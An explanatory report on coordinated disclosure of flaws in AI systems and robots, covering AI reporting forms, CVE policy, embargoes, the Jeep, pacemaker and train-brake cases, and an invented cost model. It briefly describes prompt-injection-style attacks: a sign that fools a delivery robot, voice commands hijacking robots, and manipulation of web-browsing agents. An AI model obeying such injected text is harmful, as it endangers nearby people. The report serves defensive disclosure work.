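The Software Engineering Institute launched an AI Security Incident Response Team in the summer of 2023. The team's work includes coordinating the response when an AI system has a flaw. Less than a year after the launch, McIlvenny and her colleague Gregory Touhill described the team's early lessons at a security conference (Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, 2024). CERT/CC also published its own account of lessons from AI cases in 2024.

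AI flaws don't need an entirely new institution. Coordinators have begun to handle them within their existing procedures. Longpre and colleagues, whose reporting system is described below, cite CERT/CC's 2024 account as an example. They add that people who report AI flaws still rarely use these coordinators. Many AI researchers have never heard of them.

CERT/CC once listed the difficulties that connected devices create for vulnerability disclosure. It has since concluded that many of these difficulties also affect AI systems, and it now labels each one with the kinds of system it affects most. An AI-run machine is both a connected device and an AI system, so its maker may have to deal with a slow firmware update and an unexplained model error in the same case, with different suppliers responsible for each.

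### One form, many recipients

Many companies don't make clear whether they want reports about AI. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 16% of the vendors it examined, generally model providers, specified which AI problems they would accept reports about. Another 44%, often companies that build applications on models, didn't mention AI in their policies. The remaining 39% dismissed AI-related reports or had no way to receive reports. A finder may therefore get a clearer answer from the model's developer than from the company whose product uses the model.

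For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Only three systems let people report anonymously, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 questions. Only CERT/CC and Google asked on their forms whether the finder had published the flaw or planned to. A recipient needs to know this before it joins an embargo.

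The survey found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same weakness. Finders therefore have to fill in a separate form for each company, and many probably stop after the first.

FLARE-AI, the reporting system the team built in response, replaces these forms with one. Reporters first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously, and their answers determine which later questions appear. A separate question identifies reports involving child sexual abuse material, which go to specialist authorities instead. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.

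The finder can download the finished report and send it privately, or choose recipients from a list of AI developers, coordinators, government agencies and incident databases. When the finder names a model, the system suggests the model's developer and other suitable recipients. It then sends the chosen recipients a machine-readable report, through a direct connection or by email. By default it keeps no copy, so there is no single store of unrepaired flaws for attackers to steal.

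CERT/CC is one possible recipient. Reports sent there enter VINCE, the platform it also uses for ordinary software flaws. Specialists from CERT/CC and the AI response team review each report and, if necessary, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build the technology into their products. They can also assign CVE identifiers and publish notices, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

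For a robot, this second stage matters more than the form. A finder who has tested a delivery robot may not know which AI model it uses. FLARE-AI accepts "unknown", but then it can't suggest a developer. A coordinator can ask the robot maker which model it is.

Longpre and colleagues have tested early versions of FLARE-AI with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had already found. The team has not yet measured whether it increases the number of reports, helps recipients handle them faster or improves coordination. They also leave for future work the flaws that spread when companies adapt a model, connect to it over the internet or share its training data. The sign that fools the delivery robot exploits this kind of flaw. Longpre and colleagues consulted experts mainly from North America and Europe, although many robot makers are Chinese.

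Making reports easier to send also makes it easier to tell too many people. A finder who ticks every suitable box could add a dozen parties to the embargo in a minute, and some incident databases exist to publish what they receive. Under FLARE-AI's design, developers get the full technical details and the databases get only public information. Even so, a finder who wants an embargo would do better to start with the robot maker and one coordinator.

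Majumdar and colleagues favour a different arrangement, in which companies subscribe to labels. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and so could robot makers that use it. Warnings would then reach those robot makers even if Meta didn't know they had downloaded the model. The coordination centre would have to check subscribers carefully, because the reports would also be useful to attackers.

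### A numbering authority for robots

The security firm VicOne, which helped build the database of robot weaknesses, is also a CVE numbering authority. Its disclosure policy clearly covers AI systems that control physical behaviour, including how they perceive and make decisions, although specialists still disagree about when a model flaw should receive a CVE identifier. The policy also covers robots' software, firmware and hardware, and the simulators used to train and test them. Including simulators is sensible because an attacker who alters one could make a dangerous robot pass its safety tests.

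VicOne's policy excludes generic chips and cloud services that aren't for robotics. A finder could report the delivery robot's response to the sign, but if an error in the rented servers caused it, VicOne would probably send the finder elsewhere. The wording is unclear about whether the policy covers a general-purpose model that a robot maker rents, because the model controls a robot but may run on a service that its developer offers to everyone.

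Products "clearly marked as End-of-Life" are also outside the scope. This exclusion is common and limits work on products that nobody will repair, but machines often outlast their software support. A robot that a factory uses for 15 years and the maker supports for five spends two thirds of its working life without support. A flaw discovered in year eight would still let an attacker move the robot's arm. If the flaw had no identifier, the factory's scanning tools would be unlikely to report it, and someone buying the robot second-hand might never hear of it.

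Despite the exclusion, a finder can ask another numbering authority to record these flaws. The exclusion also requires a clear end-of-life notice, so flaws in a robot whose maker has quietly stopped issuing updates may still qualify for an identifier. For long-lived machines, an identifier is useful even when no patch will follow, because it gives owners a reason to disconnect the machine or put it behind a barrier.

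VicOne, a security firm, has a commercial interest in this work because every identifier it assigns adds to the public evidence that robots need better security. It also receives reports about unrepaired flaws before the public does, and could use them to protect its own customers first. The policy doesn't address that possibility. It also doesn't set a disclosure window, and commits VicOne only to publishing after a "coordinated timeline".

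Robot makers that assign their own vulnerability identifiers have a reason to assign few, because each one is a public record of a mistake. An outside authority with robotics expertise is therefore useful. VicOne would be easier to trust in that role if it published how many requests it refuses and stated when its customers learn about a flaw.

### A 90-day embargo for agent behaviour

Some researchers already apply coordinated disclosure to the behaviour of AI agents. *Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026) examines a way to manipulate agents that browse the web and recommend services. These agents don't control physical equipment, but their makers also depend on models from several companies.

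Before releasing any materials, the team notified the providers of all six models it tested, the vendors of four browser agents and the vendors of two products that detect attacks. This came to 11 companies, counting each model developer once. Each notice included a defence that the recipient could add to an agent's instructions and started a 90-day embargo. The team extends the embargo where a company is working on a fix.

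The published paper describes the attack and gives shortened examples, but the team is withholding the full set of attack texts until the embargo ends. Even then, people will have to request the texts and accept research-only terms. The defence is available to everyone immediately, so companies that received no notice can protect their own agents. This matters because a researcher can't find every business that has built something on six popular models.

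The extension is harder to apply with 11 companies than with one. If ten have finished their repairs and the last needs another month, releasing the attack texts exposes that company's users, while waiting delays other researchers who want to test the ten repairs. Zendel and colleagues don't explain how they would choose. A company whose robot is slow to update would often finish last, so researchers who adopt this procedure for machines should decide beforehand how long one company can delay the release.

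The researchers contacted the companies that make the agents and those that supply the models and detectors. For a robot, they would also need to tell the fleet operator, which may be the only party that can keep people away from the machine while the others work on a fix.

### When the model developer considers the matter closed

Suppose the developer of the delivery robot's model releases a new version on day 70, finds that it usually ignores the sign, and closes the report. The adapter is still selling a version based on the old model, and all 300 robots use it. Or suppose the developer closed the report on day 30 because it thinks robot makers should add their own checks. In both cases the robots are still dangerous, and the operator may not have been told.

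The robot maker should warn the operator, because it knows which customers have the robot, can find out which model version they run, and can turn a technical finding such as "the model may follow text in images" into a practical instruction such as "keep the robot away from road crossings". The EU duty to tell users begins only after an attack or a severe incident, so until then the operator may have to rely on its contract or the maker's goodwill for a warning.

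After closing its own report, the model developer should tell the adapters it knows about that the old version is still vulnerable, and give them the test results for both versions. Otherwise an adapter may see the new release as an optional improvement and skip it. A developer that has decided not to repair the flaw should say so just as clearly, because the robot maker may be waiting for a new model before adding its own protection.

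If the maker doesn't act, the finder or a coordinator can publish an advisory that names the robot as well as the AI model. An operator who has never heard of the model is unlikely to realise that an advisory naming only the model applies to its machine. CERT/CC recommends sending an unresponsive maker a draft before publication, which gives the maker one more chance to contact its customers privately. Official guidance described by CPO Magazine recommends publishing advisories in a machine-readable format, on a page that needs no login or payment. An operator with several brands of robot could then check all the advisories automatically.

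Operators can also prepare for a maker that fails to warn them or goes out of business. Before buying a fleet, they can ask for a list of the models and outside services it uses, and for a contract that requires private safety warnings even during an embargo. With that list, the company running the delivery robots could follow notices about the original model. It couldn't repair the model, but it could take the robots off the road.

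## Should a flaw that could injure people be published sooner, later or in part?

Publishing in part is usually best. The finder or the maker warns people early and tells them how to stay safe, but keeps the technical details private until most machines have the fix. This works badly when switching a machine off is dangerous, or when the attack is so simple that the warning reveals it. These problems came up with cars, heart devices and trains before they did with robots.

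### The Jeep: a fix before the warning

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system. According to Fortune (2015), they disabled the transmission on Interstate 64 near St. Louis, and a truck closed in on the slowing Jeep. Andy Greenberg, the Wired journalist driving the Jeep, had agreed to take part, but the truck's driver presumably had not.

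The dates below come from the chronology the carmaker gave the road-safety regulator (FCA US, 2015) and from the researchers' paper (IOActive, 2015).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | A contractor's security test finds an open communications port in the cars' radios |
| July 2014 | FCA US begins adding protections to new cars |
| October 2014 | Miller and Valasek report the exposed service to the company |
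| March 2015 | They report that they can send commands to the car's other systems, and say they will present the work in August |
| May 2015 | They report that the service is reachable over the mobile network |
| 16 July 2015 | FCA US releases a software update |
| 21 July 2015 | Wired publishes the demonstration |
| 23 July 2015 | The mobile network, Sprint, blocks the port nationwide, and FCA US announces a recall |

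FCA US had therefore known about the open port for 18 months before it offered most owners a repair. Even then it didn't explain the danger, saying the patch was for "nothing in particular", according to The Truth About Cars' *FCA Recalls 1.4 Million Cars After Jeep Uconnect Hack* (2015). Owners had to install it from a USB drive or visit a dealer, and few people would do either without knowing about the danger.

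Sprint's block protected every car from long-range attacks without owners having to do anything. It came two days after the article, but more than two months after the researchers had told FCA US about the mobile network. The block may have needed preparation that the chronology leaves out, but it looks like something the company could have arranged before the publicity.

Miller told Scientific American, in *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, that carmakers had dismissed the pair's earlier work because it required physical access to the car, so the pair set out to hack a car remotely. They planned to withhold crucial details to prevent large-scale attacks, according to *New vulnerability lets attackers hijack Chrysler vehicles remotely*, a copy of a Verge story on thevergetoday.pages.dev. They published their long technical paper only after Sprint's block.

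On the day the article appeared, the regulator, NHTSA, asked for a formal safety recall. FCA US agreed, though it denied that the vulnerability was legally a defect. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2017) lists 1,416,903 vehicles and describes a risk of injury to occupants and people nearby.

Repairs were slow at first. The company had repaired 38% of the cars by its October 2015 report, 68% by January 2016 and 96% by October 2016, according to FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). Without the network block, well over half the cars might still have been open to long-range attack in autumn 2015.

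NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016) reports no confirmed hacking in 30 complaints and field reports that blamed, or might have blamed, hackers. Of these, 26 arrived after the Jeep article, and most concerned things like the radio or the air conditioning. So the publicity caused some false alarms but no known attacks. The publicity also came after a fix, which makes the Jeep a favourable case for publication.

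### Heart devices: a warning before the fix

On 25 August 2016 the security firm MedSec and the investment firm Muddy Waters announced that heart devices made by St. Jude Medical had serious flaws. Muddy Waters, a short-seller, had bet that St. Jude's share price would fall. *St. Jude Medical Could Have a Major Cybersecurity Problem* (Newmarker, 2016) reports that MedSec had taken its findings to Muddy Waters. The shares fell by as much as 10% on the day of the announcement.

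Patients then had to decide which experts to believe. Within a week, University of Michigan researchers said the report hadn't proved that the flaws existed (Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*). St. Jude sued for defamation. Lawyers for Muddy Waters hired a team to check the claims, and one member describes the result in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* (Cryptography Engineering). The team confirmed that MedSec had made an implantable defibrillator deliver shocks, and was itself able to send commands to one from several feet away.

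That team worked for one side, but the US government confirmed part of the problem. On 9 January 2017, 137 days after the announcement, regulators warned of a flaw in the home transmitter that sends data from the implant to the patient's doctor (Mezher (2017), in *FDA, DHS Find Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Heart Devices*). By then St. Jude had an update that would install itself over several months.

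CISA's *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017) passes on the company's advice to keep the transmitter plugged in and connected. Without that advice, a patient frightened by the news might well have unplugged it, which would have stopped both the monitoring and the update. A warning that doesn't tell people what to do can therefore lead them to make the wrong choice.

New firmware for the pacemakers themselves did not arrive until 28 August 2017, just over a year after the announcement. By then Abbott had bought St. Jude. The update took about three minutes and had to be done in a clinic, and the pacemaker ran in a basic back-up mode during the installation. Abbott's *Important Cybersecurity Advisory* (2017) gives the rates of malfunction from earlier updates. The last column applies those rates to the 465,000 affected devices in the United States, the total reported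 by the American Hospital Association (2017).

| Malfunction | Rate | Expected cases if everyone updated |
|---|---|---|
| Update fails and the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
| Device loses its settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Device stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 |

If a complete failure is as bad for the patient as a successful attack, and the update prevents every attack, then the update is worth having only if the patient's chance of being attacked over the pacemaker's remaining life is above 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000. Nobody had a reliable estimate of that chance. There were no known reports of harm to patients, and CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) notes that the code for an attack wasn't public.

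Abbott advised doctors to discuss the update at the patient's next regular visit. For patients who depended on the pacemaker for every beat, it suggested doing the update at a hospital that could replace the device if the update failed. A medical security engineer told Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix* that this was really the first time doctors had to decide whether to address a cyber threat when the fix carried a safety risk.

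Most patients in the available studies declined the update. About a quarter of 10,854 patients in one study took it, as did 3.9% of 155 in a Canadian study, according to Cardiovascular Business. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study, probably the larger of these, with no pacing failures. That is reassuring about common problems, but only about 2,700 people in the larger study took the update, too few to reveal a risk of 0.003%.

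The early announcement may have hurried the company, though nobody knows how long the company would have taken after a private report. Patients could do little with the warning until an update existed. A coordinator or regulator could have checked the claims first and published them with medical advice, which would have spared patients months of argument between the company and people betting against it.

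### Train brakes: a warning without a fix

Many American trains carry a device on the last car that exchanges radio messages with the locomotive and can apply the brakes. On 10 July 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned that an attacker could send the device false brake commands. These could stop the train suddenly or make its brakes fail, according to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*. The industry had known about the problem for 20 years, according to the headline of SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*.

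The flaw is in the radio protocol, which several makers' products share, so no single company could patch it. Siemens told customers that it planned no software fix and couldn't offer protective measures specific to its products. Railways would need new equipment. *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (mbgsec, 2025) quotes CISA as saying that the railways' trade association was pursuing replacement devices and protocols.

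The flaw's CVE identifier was reserved on 26 February, 134 days before publication, according to OpenCVE's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol Weak Authentication* (2025). Contact with the industry may have begun much earlier. After publication, CISA (2025) issued a further revision, labelled Update C, on 18 September.

The flaw can't be fixed until the railways replace the hardware. CISA had good reason to publish its advisory before then, since so many people in the industry already knew about it. A railway that reads the advisory can at least treat an unexplained brake command as a possible attack. People who live beside the tracks can do almost nothing with the warning except ask why the replacement is taking so long.

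Medical devices provide a longer record of such warnings. Menon (2026), in *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, counts 18 cybersecurity safety communications from the FDA between June 2013 and January 2025, with no reported injuries or deaths. This is limited evidence that official warnings don't routinely lead to attacks, because hospitals may mistake an attack for a malfunction, and the notices generally left out the details an attacker would need.

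### Reasons to wait

Testing takes longer when a machine can hurt someone. An engineer who changes how a warehouse arm handles commands has to check that the arm still stops when a person steps close, with different loads and at different speeds. That justifies giving the maker more time before the technical details are published, but not leaving owners uninformed, because a maker can issue a warning before it has finished a fix. Testing can also become an excuse for delay. FCA US put protections into new cars in July 2014, but owners of existing cars waited another year.

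A hurried update can injure people too. The pacemaker figures come from updates that the maker had time to test, and a rushed one could have done more harm. But a publication deadline doesn't oblige the maker to release untested software. A maker that isn't ready can tell customers to stop using the machine, which is reasonable for a robot mower but not for a pacemaker, because patients can't simply stop using it.

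A bank can refund stolen money, but no one can undo a death, so publishing too early or too late is a more serious mistake when a flaw could kill people. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who uses one flaw to direct many robots at once. If publication had even a small chance of giving an attacker that ability, a long embargo would be easy to defend. But an attacker may already know about the flaw, and then silence can also lead to deaths, because nobody has told the people near the robots to move away.

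### Reasons to warn early

An early warning lets the owners of many machines, such as mowers, protect themselves by switching the machines off. But a patient can't do that with a pacemaker, and a person who relies on a robot to get out of bed may be in more danger without it.

The owner of a delivery robot can choose to accept the risk from a flaw, but the pedestrians around it haven't been asked. They haven't agreed to publication either, which could put them in greater danger if it attracts new attackers. A private instruction to the operator or an order from a regulator usually protects them soonest. If the operator doesn't comply, a public warning may be the only protection they have left.

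Secrecy can also fail because other people may find the flaw, as the general case for deadlines assumes. A contractor found the Jeep's open port in January 2014, and by October Miller and Valasek had apparently found the same weakness independently. Neither party meant harm, and NHTSA never confirmed an attack, so the case shows only that several people can find the same flaw in a car, not that criminals will. But FCA US couldn't have known in advance who would find it next.

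### Silence, a warning or full publication?

A simple calculation helps to compare the choices for a robot flaw that will have no fix for two months. Each choice has an expected cost, made up of two parts:

- the chance of an attack × the harm it would do × the share of machines still running
- the cost of switching off every machine × the share that owners switch off

All the inputs here are invented. The harm and the costs are in points, which put injuries, damage and lost service on one scale.

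| | Silence | Warning without details | Full publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack before the fix | 10% | 12% | 50% |
| Share of machines switched off | 0% | 50% | 60% |

Full publication gets a slightly higher share because a working demonstration attracts more attention. The next table applies these figures to three kinds of machine. The last three columns give the expected harm, so lower is better.

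| Machine | Harm if attacked | Cost of switching all off | Silence | Warning | Full publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner | 100 | 2 | 10 | **7** | 21 |
| Warehouse arm | 1,000 | 60 | 100 | **90** | 236 |
| Care robot | 1,000 | 400 | **100** | 260 | 440 |

For the warehouse arm, a warning leads to 12% × 1,000 × 50% = 60 points of expected harm and 50% × 60 = 30 points of lost work. An attack on the care robot does as much harm, but switching the robot off does far more harm than switching off the arm, because someone may fall or miss a meal. That difference alone makes a warning the worse choice. Owners of vacuum cleaners can sweep the floor instead, so warning them is clearly better.

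The result for the arm is close. Silence would be better than a warning if the loss from stopping all the arms exceeded 80 points. For vacuums, a warning is better than silence only if more than a fifth of owners act on it, and for warehouses, only if more than a third do. Otherwise the warning mainly informs attackers.

A maker of warehouse robot arms usually knows its customers and can warn them privately. If 90% of them stopped their arms and the chance of an attack stayed at 10%, the expected loss would fall to 64 points, lower than for any of the public options. A maker of robot vacuum cleaners may be able to reach most of its customers only through a public warning.

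The ranking depends most on whether attackers already know about the flaw. If the chance of an attack is 60% regardless of what anyone publishes, silence becomes the worst choice for all three machines. This is true even for the care robot, where the expected loss is 600 points for silence, 500 for a warning and 480 for full publication. Full publication does slightly better than a warning only because of the assumption that more owners would react to it.

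The calculation leaves out the possibility that publication could push a slow maker to release a fix sooner. It also gives harm to a passer-by the same weight as equal harm to the owner. Someone who thinks people deserve extra protection from risks they never accepted would give the passer-by's harm more weight, and would favour a warning more often.

### Interim measures

Owners can often do better than running the machine normally or switching it off, by taking an interim measure that reduces the danger until the fix arrives. Suppose the maker of the care robot recommends slow movement with a carer present, and this prevents 80% of the harm, with a loss of 20 points if everyone does it. If half the owners follow the advice, the total loss from a public warning falls from 260 points to 82, which makes the warning better than silence.

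A speed limit is the most obvious measure for a machine that moves. Halving the speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter and gives people more time to get out of the way. But an attacker who controls the robot's main software can override a limit set there, so the limit has to be set in a separate safety controller that the attacker can't reach. Even then, it helps little if the danger comes from a blade or a hot liquid, or if the robot is lifting a patient. Built-in protections often have similar gaps. CERT/CC noted that the safety systems in the recalled cars reduced the effects of such an attack but did not completely prevent it.

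Disabling a feature can remove the attacker's route. Sprint's block did this for long-range attacks on the Jeep. In 2018 the medical company Medtronic disconnected its programmers, the machines that clinics use to adjust heart implants, from the network that supplied their updates, because the programmers didn't properly check the connection. Menon also describes some St. Jude defibrillators that couldn't accept new firmware, but whose radios doctors could turn off. Each measure has a drawback, such as a robot with its radio disabled being safer from strangers but possibly unable to receive the maker's next update.

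The maker may have to choose between protecting everyone quietly and explaining why. If it used its server to apply the care robot's restriction to every machine without an announcement, the expected harm would be only 40 points. It would then make sense to restrict the machines first and publish the warning soon after. Restrictions are less likely to last if they are kept secret, because a carer who finds that the robot has slowed down for no apparent reason may look for a way to undo them.

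Requiring a human operator works if that person can see the machine and has a stop button that doesn't depend on the compromised software. A remote supervisor is a weaker safeguard because an attacker may be able to disconnect them, as a flaw in the Vision 60 robot dog allowed. One person also can't watch 300 delivery robots closely. Another option is to keep the machine away from places where it is dangerous, as in Waymo's recalls of its self-driving cars.

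The last resort is a notice to stop using the machine, and if the machine keeps someone alive, the notice has to come with a substitute. In June 2019 the FDA warned that strangers could change the settings of certain Medtronic insulin pumps and that no update could fix them. Medtronic recalled 11 models. Patients still needed insulin, so the FDA told them to keep the pump under their control, not share its serial number and watch their glucose levels while they waited for a replacement.

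Businesses also need a substitute for robots they have to shut down. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* advises companies to plan, before anyone finds a flaw, how they would take a fleet of robots offline and what the downtime would cost. Recorded Future sells security information, but the advice is sound. Vermeer and colleagues point out that trained people might be scarce if robots had taken over their jobs. A warehouse can obey a stop-use notice at once if it still has workers who can do a robotic arm's job, but it may keep the arm running despite the risk if it let those workers go years earlier.

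### When the warning gives the attack away

Withholding details works when an attacker needs them. A reader who learned in 2015 that someone could hijack a Jeep through its radio still needed months of work to repeat the attack. After reporting the exposed service in October 2014, Miller and Valasek themselves took until May 2015 to report that they could reach it over the mobile network.

Partial publication works much less well when the attack is something anyone can say or write. Recorded Future describes demonstrations at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, in which voice commands hijacked robots. If a care robot lets go of a patient whenever a stranger tells it to, a warning that "the robot may obey strangers' voices" gives away nearly the whole attack. There is no code to withhold, and leaving out the exact words would delay an attacker by perhaps an afternoon.

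Small changes to a printed sign can make an attack fail, so an attacker who knows only that signs can work may still need many attempts. Withholding the successful design is worthwhile in that case, but it achieves little if almost any plain instruction works. Before publication, the finder can check which is true by giving a few people only the draft warning and letting them try to reproduce the attack on a robot in a safe place.

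If a warning reveals the attack, the chance of an attack rises to 50%, the same as for full publication. The expected harm from the warning about the warehouse arm then rises from 90 points to 280, compared with 100 for silence. But other people will also discover a trick that simple. If the chance of an attack under silence is 40%, silence has an expected harm of 400 points and the warning is better again.

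Giving an instruction without the reason, as with the delivery robots' operators, can sometimes avoid the problem. For the care robot, the instruction could be "Don't let the robot lift anyone until further notice". A notice can also tell carers to keep visitors out of the room during lifting, though a clever reader might guess why. Unlike a fleet operator, a carer may have no contract with the maker, so the instruction needs to come from someone the carer has reason to believe, such as the maker or a regulator.
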